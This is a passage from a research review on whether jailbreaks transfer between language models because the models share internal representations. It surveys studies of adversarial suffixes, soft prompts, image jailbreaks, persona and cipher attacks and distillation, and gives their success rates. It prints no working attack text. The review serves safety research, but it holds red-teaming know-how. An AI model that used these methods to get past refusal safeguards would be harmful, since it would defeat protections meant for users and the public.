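*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), one of three re-examinations that year, identified two ways in which bigger models can get higher similarity scores without having more similar representations. Wider models have more dimensions, which raises chance-level CKA. Deeper models have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers between them, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above their average.

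Their correction is to shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle at every layer, and to compute the best-layer score again. Repeating this many times gives a threshold $\tau$ that chance alone would exceed only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

so a raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25.

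Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86 before correction and 0.45 after. The correction made little difference to neighbour overlap, for which the correlation stayed near 0.85, because chance-level overlap is only $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width of the models. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those inputs are, and say that this "refines rather than refutes" the original hypothesis.

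*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores distances. It takes the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs in each model and counts the links the two networks share. This measure also rose with ability after correction, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968. Models therefore seem to share relations across the whole set of inputs as well as between close neighbours.

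When You and colleagues also required the distances to agree, most of the similarity disappeared. They gave each shared link a weight of

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{t}\right)$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and $t$ sets the tolerance. With $t = 0.1$, between 35% and 39% of the similarity remained, and with $t = 0.01$ less than 6%. The second setting is extremely strict, because two lengths that differ by 5% already count for less than a hundredth of a match. The more informative result is that the rise with ability also flattened as the tolerance shrank.

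If two language models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, an adversarial prompt that works on one may fail on the other. The prompt has to move the activation far enough to change refusal into an answer, and a shift that is large enough in one model may be too small in the other.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also doubted the evidence from neighbours. The original test used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, so a model often had no close neighbour, as in the example with two harmful requests. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap at $k = 10$ fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the small set, both kinds of model might match a car with another car, but with millions of alternatives the vision model found a car in the same pose and the language model found a caption about the same make. They conclude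 that the models share coarse categories without sharing a representation.

Their result does not carry over directly to two language models. Pairs of models that both process pictures, or both process text, kept a stable overlap as the set grew. Two language models also learn from much the same kind of text, so they probably agree in more detail than a language model and a vision model do. But the example of the cars is relevant to refusal, because two models that both separate harmful from harmless requests will score well on a small mixed set even if they divide up the harmful requests quite differently.

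*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection that more data cannot remove. If an internal state occurs both with dangerous requests and with alarming language, correlations alone cannot settle whether it represents danger, alarm, or either one. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It arises when researchers ask whether a refusal direction reflects danger or only an alarming tone, and a high similarity score between two models does not resolve it. Interventions help because they show what a model uses the activation for.

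### Same attacks, different activations

Transfer also doesn't require matching activations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) proves this with two simple networks that compute the same output from different activations.

The first network turns an input $x$ into an activation $\phi(x)$ with $H$ numbers, then takes the inner product with a fixed vector $w$, called the readout:

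$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

One can think of $f(x)$ as a score for refusing and of $w$ as the direction along which the network reads refusal. The second network transforms the activations with an invertible matrix $Q$ and changes its readout to compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{T}w$$

Its output is

$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^T w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot(QQ^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x) = f(x)$$

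The two networks therefore give the same output for every input, whatever $Q$ is. If an attacker changes the text from $x$ to $x'$, both networks' scores change from $f(x)$ to $f(x')$, so every adversarial prompt transfers with exactly the same effect.

Now suppose that the attacker leaves the text alone and adds a vector $\delta$ to the activation. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$. The second network's output changes by

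$$\tilde w\cdot\delta = (Q^T w)\cdot\delta = w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

The effects of a particular $\delta$ are equal only if $w\cdot(Q\delta) = w\cdot\delta$. For every $\delta$ to carry over, $Q^Tw$ must equal $w$. Since $Q^Tw$ is the second network's readout, both networks must then read refusal along the same direction in the same coordinates.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues then worked out how much of an attack survives when $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection. If the attacker may add a vector of length $\varepsilon$, the most effective choice points along the readout, $\delta = \varepsilon w/\|w\|$. The share of its effect that carries over to the second network is

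$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2}$$

which is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. After a random rotation, the copy is equally likely to point in any direction, so $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length one. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so each has an average of $1/H$. $R$ is therefore 0 on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$. For large $H$ it nearly follows a bell curve, which gives an average size of

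$$E|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For $H = 4096$ this is about 0.012. A perturbation that works perfectly on the first network has about 1% of that effect on the second, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues describe the effect as falling exponentially with the number of dimensions, but by their own formula its average size falls only with the square root. What falls exponentially is the chance of a large effect:

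$$P(|R|\ge t) \le 2\,e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, the chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over is less than three in a billion.

### What the proof implies for premise 3

The fact that a jailbreak works on two models does not by itself show how similar their activations are. In the proof, text transfers perfectly for any invertible $Q$, including one that stretches the activations until neither their arrangement nor their coordinates match.

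The proof weakens premise 3 less than it may seem to, because it assumes that the two networks agree on every input, including adversarial ones. Transfer follows immediately from that assumption. Real models agree on most ordinary requests because their developers train them towards similar answers, but safety training covers only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. If two models also fail on the same strange prompt, that match needs an explanation. A shared arrangement is one possible explanation, and the proof does not make it less likely. The proof shows that we cannot deduce shared internals from transfer alone, but we can still infer them if they are the best explanation for it.

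The result on activations doesn't count against premise 3 either. If $Q$ is a rotation, the two networks have exactly the same arrangement, yet a perturbation copied from one has almost no effect on the other. We would therefore expect copying activations between models to fail even if they represented refusal in the same way, up to a rotation. Testing the premise would require first finding a rotation that maps one model's activations onto the other's.

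### Soft prompts and image classifiers

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the contrast on image classifiers. They trained ten networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting point, and each reached about 95% accuracy. Image changes that fooled one network often fooled the others. Changes to the activations at a hidden layer fooled the source network just as well but rarely fooled the others, though they had some success at the first layer tested.

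For language models, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues used soft prompts, which directly supply the lists of numbers that would normally come from tokens and so need not correspond to any text. They computed soft prompts that made a model answer harmful requests, then placed them in front of requests to other models whose activations had the same length. The eight models included versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Soft prompts that worked on the source model were overwhelmingly ineffective on the others.

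They then fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three different datasets, saving each version every 200 steps up to step 800. This gave 13 closely related models, including the original. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these models, and many worked as well on the target as on the source.

| | Average cosine | Raw CKA | Transfer of soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions of one model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | consistent, often complete |
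| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 | almost none |

The average cosines fit the theory well. Fine-tuned versions of a model keep nearly the same coordinates because fine-tuning changes the existing weights only slightly. Independent models have unrelated coordinates, so a list of numbers that has a definite effect in one model acts almost like random noise in another. However, the comparison does not show that shared coordinates are the cause, because versions of one model also share almost everything else, including most of their behaviour.

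The CKA values are much less informative. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues computed them from 100 samples of web text. For models with 2,048 to 5,120 dimensions, unrelated random activations would score between 0.95 and 0.98 on a sample of that size. The formula in the paper also omits the centring step. If all of a model's activations share a large common component, every entry in its table of inner products is about the same, and uncentred CKA approaches 1 for any two such models. Two independent models could therefore score 0.99 whether or not their activations have the same arrangement. Premise 3 is about that arrangement, which the experiment does not measure.

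### Why image jailbreaks rarely transfer

The theory grew out of a puzzling result with vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. An attacker can alter a picture until the model answers harmful requests that accompany it. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models and found almost no transfer of these pictures between models. This was puzzling because adversarial pictures transfer between image classifiers and adversarial text transfers between language models.

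The altered picture always worked on the model it was computed for, across a wide range of requests. It did not work on other models, even those with the same vision component or the same underlying language model. A picture computed against eight models at once worked on all eight, but on none outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between near-copies. In one test, four models started from identical components and learned from overlapping data. A picture computed on one raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the source model was about 87.5%. In another test, they kept training a single model on the same data, and the picture gradually lost its effect. By the end of the third pass through the data, the score was about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack. Changing from one stage of training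 to two prevented transfer completely. When they computed the picture on eight near-copies of the target, it transferred almost completely to every target except the two-stage model.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues base their explanation on how these models are built. A vision component turns the picture into a list of features, and a small trained connector converts the features into activations for the language model. The language model receives these activations much like a soft prompt, instead of receiving tokens as it does for text. Each model's connector learns its own conversion, so the same picture reaches two language models in different coordinates.

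Two further experiments support this. Adversarial text computed on pairs of vision-language models did transfer to 14 others, although the success rate varied from 0% to 100% between targets. It seemed to transfer best to models that shared a language model with those it was computed on, while the vision component made little difference. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues also found that no two models had similar activations just after the connector, although models built on the same language model had very similar activations in the final layer. When they computed a perturbation directly on the activations after the connector instead of on the image, it transferred.

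This makes the connector a likely cause, but the analogy with soft prompts is not exact, because every vision-language model can take a picture as input, just as it can take text. By the logic of the proof, two models with the same behaviour would be vulnerable to the same pictures, however different their connectors were. The failure of image jailbreaks to transfer therefore shows that these models behave differently on adversarial pictures, and the mismatch after the connector explains where the difference arises. A picture also gives an attacker many continuous values to adjust, which may make it easier to find an attack that exploits the peculiarities of a single model.

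Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues mention studies in which other kinds of adversarial images did transfer between vision-language models. Some of these images had meaningful content, some were designed only to elicit generally toxic output, and some were designed for one particular request rather than for any request. Schaeffer and colleagues say that serious efforts mostly failed to produce such transfer, but they do not claim it is impossible.

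Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues note several limits to their conclusions. Real networks differ by more than a random rotation. The soft prompts were unstable, and their strength on the source model varied widely between runs. The vision-language experiments covered only models with a separate connector, not those that process images and text together from the start. Their similarity measures are heuristics, and nobody has proved them sufficient for predicting whether an attack will transfer between two models.

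The measurements of similarity between language models used ordinary web text, most of which no model would refuse to discuss. Two models could represent such text similarly and still differ in how they represent the requests they refuse. A similarity score relevant to premise 3 would have to come from requests near the boundary between refusing and answering, and be corrected for chance similarity.

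## Whether models with similar representations fall to the same prompts

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) make the most direct case for premise 3 in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They measured how similarly 20 open models represent harmless requests, and found that models with more similar representations tended to fall to the same jailbreaks. They then trained three pairs of models to make them more alike, and jailbreaks transferred better within each pair.

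### Twenty models and 10,329 prompts

Angell and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They put each of 313 harmful requests into 33 forms of attack, which gave 10,329 prompts. They collected ten answers to each prompt from each model, about two million in all. Another language model scored every answer from 0, for a safe or irrelevant reply, to 1, for a fully harmful and helpful one.

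The average of the ten scores is the prompt's strength on that model. A prompt counts as successful if at least one of its ten scores is 0.5 or higher. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both 0 and 1.

To compare two models, Angell and colleagues used a version of nearest-neighbour overlap. They gave both models 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public training set, and took the activation at the last token before the answer, four-fifths of the way through the layers. With 100 neighbours per instruction, they divided the number of neighbour links the two models shared by the number that appeared in either. If the models have a share $S$ of their neighbours in common, the score is

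$$\frac{S}{2 - S}$$

so a score of 0.5 means that two-thirds of the neighbours match. With this many instructions, unrelated models would share only about 1% of their neighbours, so chance similarity is not much of a concern here.

### How the transfer score works

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues asked how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. Their score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick at random one prompt $p$ that succeeded on the target and one prompt $q$ that failed there, and let $\mu$ be a prompt's strength on the source. Then

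$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(\mu_p > \mu_q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\mu_p = \mu_q)$$

A score of 1 means that every prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than every prompt that failed. A score of 0.5 means that a prompt's strength on the source predicts whether it works on the target no better than guessing.

Suppose five prompts have strengths of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 on the source, and only the first and third succeed on the target. The success is the stronger prompt in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

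Unlike a transfer rate, this score does not rise merely because the target is easy to break, but it does rise when some prompts are strong against every model. In the earlier example of 20 strong and 80 weak attacks, where the two models had nothing in common except the attacks' general strength, the AUROC for a single try on the target would be about 0.88. A high score for one pair is therefore weak evidence of shared representations. Higher scores for pairs with more similar activations would be better evidence.

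### Similar and dissimilar pairs

AUROC tended to be higher for more similar pairs of models, though the relation was loose. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. In this sample, similarity seems to have been sufficient for jailbreaks to transfer, but not necessary. Prompts that are strong against most models could explain the high AUROCs among dissimilar pairs. In a talk on the work, Angell (2026) said that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer and might be a proxy for something else.

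The fit was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues infer that the relation strengthens with scale. But only six of the models are that large, which gives just 15 pairs. Three of those pairs match one 70-billion-parameter Llama with another, and a fourth matches two sizes of Qwen 2.5. If these four pairs of related models lie at the top of the trend, the argument about separately developed models depends mostly on the other 11.

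The full sample also has only 190 distinct points, each counted twice. Twenty models give 380 ordered pairs, but similarity is the same in both directions, and Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over both. This averaging hides any difference between attacking a weak model with a robust model's jailbreaks and doing the reverse.

The 190 points also aren't independent, because each model appears in 19 of them. If one very small model represented text in an unusual way and was also too weak to give useful answers to most jailbreaks, it would contribute 19 points with low similarity and probably low transfer. The plot would then show a trend that came from a single model. A significance test should therefore shuffle the 20 models rather than the 190 points.

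Family membership is a bigger problem for premise 3. Of the 190 pairs, 57 are within a family, and Angell said that these were more similar than the rest, perhaps because the models had learned from the same data or from one another. The absence of weak transfer among highly similar pairs may therefore be mostly due to pairs from the same family. The argument from transfer concerns models from different developers, so the trend among the other 133 pairs matters most.

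The choice of layer probably makes the result look slightly stronger than it is. Angell and colleagues measured similarity four-fifths of the way through each network because similarity at that depth best predicted transfer, and a measure chosen for its fit to one set of models will usually fit new models less well. An activation so late in the network, just before the answer, probably also reflects what the model is about to write, in which case the measure already includes some similarity in behaviour.

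### Harmless requests as a yardstick

Angell and colleagues measured similarity on harmless instructions so that refusal mechanisms would not affect the score. At the talk, a listener objected that a Llama model would have almost the same activations before and after refusal training but completely different refusals. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a weaker basis for comparison, so a correlation with jailbreaks is a stronger result.

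Both seem right. It is striking that the arrangement of ordinary requests predicts anything about jailbreaks. But the measure excludes refusal by design, so the correlation supports only a shared way of representing text in general, which is not enough to establish premise 3. All 20 models had also gone through safety training. A sample that included models without it might well contain pairs with highly similar representations that fail on very different prompts.

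*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* provides some evidence that models with the same training can fall to different prompts, even though they should represent harmless text much alike. Only 13 of its roughly 3,200 prompts (about 0.4%) broke all 150 models. Its standard for a shared vulnerability is much stricter, since the prompt must work on each model at least nine times in ten. Similar models may therefore be vulnerable to the same prompts some of the time but differ in which prompts break them reliably.

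### Training one model on another's answers

A correlation across existing models cannot separate similarity from everything else that relatives share, so Angell and colleagues intervened. They used distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). They did this with three pairs from different families:

- Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen 2.5 7B.
- Qwen 2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B.
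- Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen 2.5 14B.

The researchers trained each student for one pass over the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. This kind of fine-tuning tends to erase a model's refusals, so they mixed in 5,120 refusals that the student itself had generated in response to harmful requests. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

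Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off. Gemma and Qwen 14B gained the most, from 0.28 to 0.42, which means their share of common neighbours rose from about 44% to 59%. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These gains are large, given that few of the original pairs scored above 0.5. However, the 10,000 instructions used to measure similarity come from the same Alpaca collection as the training set, so part of the gain may be specific to instructions the student was trained on. Distillation within a family barely changed similarity.

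To measure transfer, Angell and colleagues selected the prompts that were strong on the student and averaged their success on the teacher. This average rose during training for all three pairs, whatever threshold they used for a strong prompt. They also computed new suffixes on each student before and after distillation, and the suffixes from the distilled student always transferred better. They report that the improvement was marginal for the smallest student and about 50% or more for the larger ones.

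### What distillation changed

The teacher doesn't change, so when the set of prompts is fixed, the transfer score can rise only because different prompts now count as strong on the student. This can happen if the student becomes vulnerable to prompts that already worked on the teacher. Angell and colleagues describe the rise this way when they write that the student inherits the teacher's vulnerabilities. The score can also rise if prompts that never worked on the teacher stop working on the student.

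In Angell's example of the latter, a well-known persona prompt had a strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B but worked poorly on its teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen began to refuse it after distillation. Suppose that 1,000 prompts were strong on the student, that 300 of them used this persona and all failed on the teacher, and that the other 700 had an average success of 0.5 on the teacher. The transfer score would start at 0.35. Once the student resisted the persona, those 300 prompts would drop out of the average and the score would rise to 0.5, although no prompt had become more effective against either model.

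The student may not have learned this resistance from Llama. The training mixture contained thousands of the student's own refusals, and training on these could have had the same effect. When a listener asked whether the robustness came from the teacher or was a side effect of fine-tuning, Angell said there wasn't enough evidence to tell. Distilling the same student from a second teacher would help answer the question. If the student's weaknesses then came to match Llama's just as closely, Llama's answers could not be the reason for the match.

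The new suffixes are better evidence because they are attacks on the distilled student itself, and a larger share of their effect transferred to the teacher. But the experiment covers only one kind of computed attack, three pairs of models and one training setting.

The causal claim has a deeper problem, because distillation directly trains the student to behave like the teacher and changes its activations in the process. Transfer could rise because the two models now respond alike, whether or not their activations match. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that two networks with identical behaviour are vulnerable to exactly the same text prompts, however different their activations are. Similar activations can therefore affect transfer only through the models' behaviour.

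Angell and colleagues can fairly reply that the student copied only harmless answers. Those answers didn't show how to respond to a jailbreak, so the effect must have spread through something the model uses for both harmless and adversarial requests. A general way of representing text is a good candidate, and so are general habits, such as how readily a model adopts a role or follows an odd instruction about format. Neither is a representation of refusal, and the only refusals in the training mixture were the student's own.

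A cleaner experiment would train two students to match the teacher's answers equally well, while pushing one student's activations towards the teacher's and the other's away. If jailbreaks then transferred better from the first student, similar activations would help transfer beyond the effect of matching answers. The distillation experiment cannot make this comparison. The paper's wording has also softened. The 2025 version states that the added similarity "causally improves" transfer, while the abstract of the 2026 version states that it "systematically increases" transfer.

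### Personas and ciphers

Angell and colleagues also report that persona-style jailbreaks, which place the request in a role or a story or give it a respectable purpose, transfer far more often than ciphers, which encode or garble the request. They take this as support for their view that attacks in natural language exploit the representation that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

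But a cipher can also fail because the target model cannot decode it, and 14 of the 20 models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. In an example from Angell, a model given a request without its vowels guessed at its meaning and gave a harmless answer. The judge scores such a reply at or near 0, as it would a refusal. If a larger model decodes the request and answers it, the prompt seems not to have transferred, although the smaller model's refusal mechanism may never have been triggered.

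A model that decodes a request well may also be better at recognising that it is harmful, which would make the attack less likely to work. To separate the two explanations, one could test each model on harmless text in the same cipher and keep only the pairs in which both models can read it. If ciphers still transferred poorly, Angell and colleagues' explanation would look much stronger.

Persona prompts may also transfer better than ciphers because they are stronger in general. Angell said they were the most successful class overall as well as the most transferable, so a fair comparison would match persona prompts and ciphers of equal strength. Prompts within a class also differ widely. The persona prompt that Qwen learned to refuse, for example, had worked very well on only about three to six of the 20 models.

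Angell doubts that one mechanism explains every class. Computed suffixes seem to interfere with the refusal direction, whereas a persona may bring a model's training to be helpful into conflict with its training to be harmless, and make helpfulness prevail. Any two models with both kinds of training would be open to that conflict, even if they represented it differently. But if personas lower the refusal signal in most models while the models still recognise harm, as *HARC* found in Llama 3.1 8B, their wide transfer would suggest a common weakness in the link between harm and refusal. That would bear more directly on premise 3 than similarity scores on harmless instructions can.

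### Predicting susceptibility from behaviour

Answers alone also carry a good deal of information about jailbreaks. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared 82 models from 24 providers without looking at any activations. They sent the models a set of test prompts, or probes, and used a separate program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that captures its meaning. The distance between models A and B over $m$ probes is

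$$D_{AB} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \|\mu_{Aj} - \mu_{Bj}\|^2}$$

where $\mu_{Aj}$ is the average list for A's answers to probe $j$. Models that answer alike are close together. Helm and colleagues then predicted how often jailbreaks would succeed on a new model from the results for the models near it.

They tested whether behavioural likeness could pick out the most susceptible quarter of models. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for guessing. With 50 probes instead of the full 2,622, behavioural likeness alone scored 0.87. Combining it with the success rate of those 50 probes raised the score to 0.94. For these figures, a simple judge counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

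Most of the 0.94 comes from testing the model directly. At 50 probes, the combined prediction gave 84% of the weight to the model's own success rate. Similarity to other models helps more when there are few probes. With five probes, similarity alone scored 0.67, compared with 0.59 for direct testing. The combination also predicted success rates better than the average for the same provider's other models did, so a model's behaviour provides information beyond who developed it.

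Harmless probes predicted susceptibility about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. Helm and colleagues suggest that the answers reflect a general posture rather than weaknesses in particular areas. This resembles Angell and colleagues' result with harmless instructions, but Helm and colleagues' probes came from a collection of adversarial conversations and were not always innocent in tone. In a later test on 100 non-harmful probes, models complied only 73% of the time even without a defence. The distances may therefore partly reflect how often models visibly refuse, which is obviously related to jailbreak resistance.

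Unlike Angell and colleagues, Helm and colleagues predicted each model's overall rate of successful attacks. This rate measures how easily a model breaks but not which prompts break it, and two models could each fall to 30% of prompts without having one in common. The study therefore does not show that similar behaviour explains transfer better than similar activations do, but it does show that similarity in ordinary answers is a serious rival explanation that a test of premise 3 should include. The natural test would use both measures to predict which jailbreaks a pair of models share, holding the strength of each prompt constant, and check whether activations improve on predictions from behaviour alone.

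Their experiment on defences is closer to a test of shared reactions. For each of 23 models, they chose the example refusal that most reduced jailbreaks when placed before the prompt, then tried it on other models. An example from the model with the most similar behaviour cut the jailbreak success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for one from a model by the same provider. With a language model as judge, the reductions were closer, at 22.1 and 21.2 points. The examples also increased refusals of harmless requests by about as much as they reduced harmful answers, so models that behave alike may mainly share a tendency to copy the example refusal.

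Helm and colleagues then kept the model fixed and varied only its system prompt. Across 100 versions of Gemma 3 4B, the share of successful jailbreaks ranged from 22% to 80%. Although all the versions had the same weights, and so the same learned representation of refusal, similarity in behaviour helped to identify the most vulnerable ones. If changing the system prompt can affect the success rate this much in one model, two developers' models could share a representation of refusal and still differ widely in how often it stops a jailbreak.

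## Whether shared training explains transfer

The source and target models are only partly independent, although people who argue from transfer usually describe them as independently trained. Each developer starts from its own random weights and runs its own training, but developers use much of the same material, and some train on the answers of other companies' models. If two models are similar because of a common source, the similarity is not evidence that separate training converges on one representation of refusal. Common training does not refute premise 3, because the models could still share that representation, but the similarity might disappear if developers changed their data.

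### What developers have in common

Large language models learn mostly from text scraped from the web. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't measure how much the data behind closed models overlaps. Public training datasets overlap heavily, because the best-known ones, such as C4, FineWeb and DCLM, all start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Developers can also take examples of refusal from public datasets. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* took 110,800 safety examples from three such datasets and the same number from five others, including some that NVIDIA used to train its own models. Developers of closed models mostly don't disclose whether they use these datasets.

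Chat models also receive their input in similar formats, typically a standing instruction, then the user's message, then a marker for the model's own turn. The details differ, but these differences don't seem to prevent transfer. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), computed suffixes worked even on models that divide text into different tokens.

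The strongest claims about training on other models' answers come from a joint advisory that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued in September about distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. DeepSeek alone allegedly drew on 12 models from four American companies.

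China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. U.S. agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but their disclosures do not measure its role in China's wider AI sector, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

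Even if the accusations are accurate, the alleged distillation would explain only some of the similarity between models. For DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, the advisory lists copied skills such as reasoning, software engineering and customer-service dialogue, but not refusals. Copying skills could still spread vulnerabilities, since jailbreaks transferred better in Angell and colleagues' experiment after student models had copied only harmless answers. But the advisory dates Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, too late to have affected Qwen 2.5, the Alibaba family in that experiment, which came out in 2024.

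### Early evidence from Vicuna

Distillation was already a possible explanation in 2023. Zou and colleagues computed their suffixes on Vicuna, which had learned from conversations with ChatGPT, and on Guanaco. They then added the suffixes to 388 harmful requests and sent these to commercial models, all of which newer ones have since replaced:

| Target model | Request alone | Best suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of four suffixes |
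|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Zou and colleagues suggest that the attacks worked well on the GPT models because Vicuna is in some sense a distilled version of ChatGPT. Earlier research on image models had found that attacks transfer better between distilled models than between independent ones.

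The table supports this only in part. Suffixes computed on Vicuna alone worked far better on the GPT models than on Claude 1, but they worked almost as well on Google's PaLM 2 as on the GPT models. PaLM 2's figure is inflated, however, because it had eight chances to comply with each request. Suffixes computed on both Vicuna and Guanaco were much more effective against Claude 1, although the paper mentions no link between Guanaco and Claude 1. Claude 2 resisted nearly every attack, so differences in robustness could account for much of the pattern.

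Zou and colleagues proposed a better test, distilling Claude and GPT-4 in the same way to see whether attacks on them improved. They found that suffixes computed on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's answers transferred best. But that result is an average over several closed models, so it doesn't show whether the gain was on Claude in particular, as the distillation hypothesis predicts.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, found much less transfer. They computed suffixes on some of 13 open models and tried them on the rest. Transfer was inconsistent, and suffixes from one group of source models typically failed on most of the others. Models trained to refuse through preference optimisation seemed robust, while models with only fine-tuning did not. The paper's first version, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*,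 called the preference-optimised models extremely hard to jailbreak.

This difference is evidence that common web text does not fully explain transfer, since both groups of models had learned from it. It is weaker evidence about whether their representations differ. If even suffixes computed directly on a model rarely break it, suffixes computed on other models would be expected to fail too.

Other results suggest that preference optimisation does not reliably protect a model. Zou and colleagues computed a suffix directly on Llama 2 7B, a preference-optimised model, and it worked on 84% of new requests. The suffixes that Ball, Hasrati and colleagues computed later also jailbroke Llama 2. However, suffixes computed on Qwen almost always failed on Llama 3.2, which is consistent with what Meade and colleagues reported about transfer.

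### 150 models with known histories

None of these studies could vary one part of a model's training while holding the rest fixed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026) did so with small models. Its researchers started from base models that an earlier project had pretrained on 25 mixtures of data, or recipes, with three runs for each recipe. The three runs differed only in their seed, the number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models of about a billion parameters each, which form three kinds of pair:

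- Twins come from the same pretraining run and differ only in the order of their safety training.
- Same-recipe pairs come from separate pretraining runs on the same data.
- Cross-recipe pairs come from runs on different data.

Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automated judge labelled the answers. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its answers that were not refusals. For each pair of models, the researchers correlated the two models' vulnerabilities across the prompts.

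With only 20 answers per prompt, even two copies of one model would not correlate perfectly. The study therefore uses a standard correction:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $r_{ab}$ is the raw correlation between models $a$ and $b$, and $\rho_a$ is the reliability of model $a$, meaning the expected correlation between two separate sets of 20 of its answers. The researchers estimated $\rho_a$ by comparing each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones. For a typical pair of twins, with reliabilities of about 0.95, the correction raises the correlation from 0.933 to 0.985.

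| | Twins | Same-recipe pairs | Cross-recipe pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| The same, after removing the effects of template and request | 0.946 | 0.421 | 0.365 |
| Transfer ratio for the strongest tenth of prompts | 0.994 | 0.931 | 0.919 |
| Prompts reliable on one model that are also reliable on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |

The correlation was 0.173 lower between models from separate pretraining runs of the same recipe than between twins, which share a run. It was only another 0.032 lower between models trained with different recipes. In all 25 recipes, twins agreed most, same-recipe pairs less, and cross-recipe pairs least. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on its twin in 67% of cases, but on a model from another run of the same recipe in only 27%.

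Sharing a seed does not by itself make twins alike. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice with the same starting weights and data order, but tiny differences in the chips' arithmetic made the runs diverge from the first step. After safety training, models from these repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for ordinary pairs trained with that recipe than to the 0.985 for twins.

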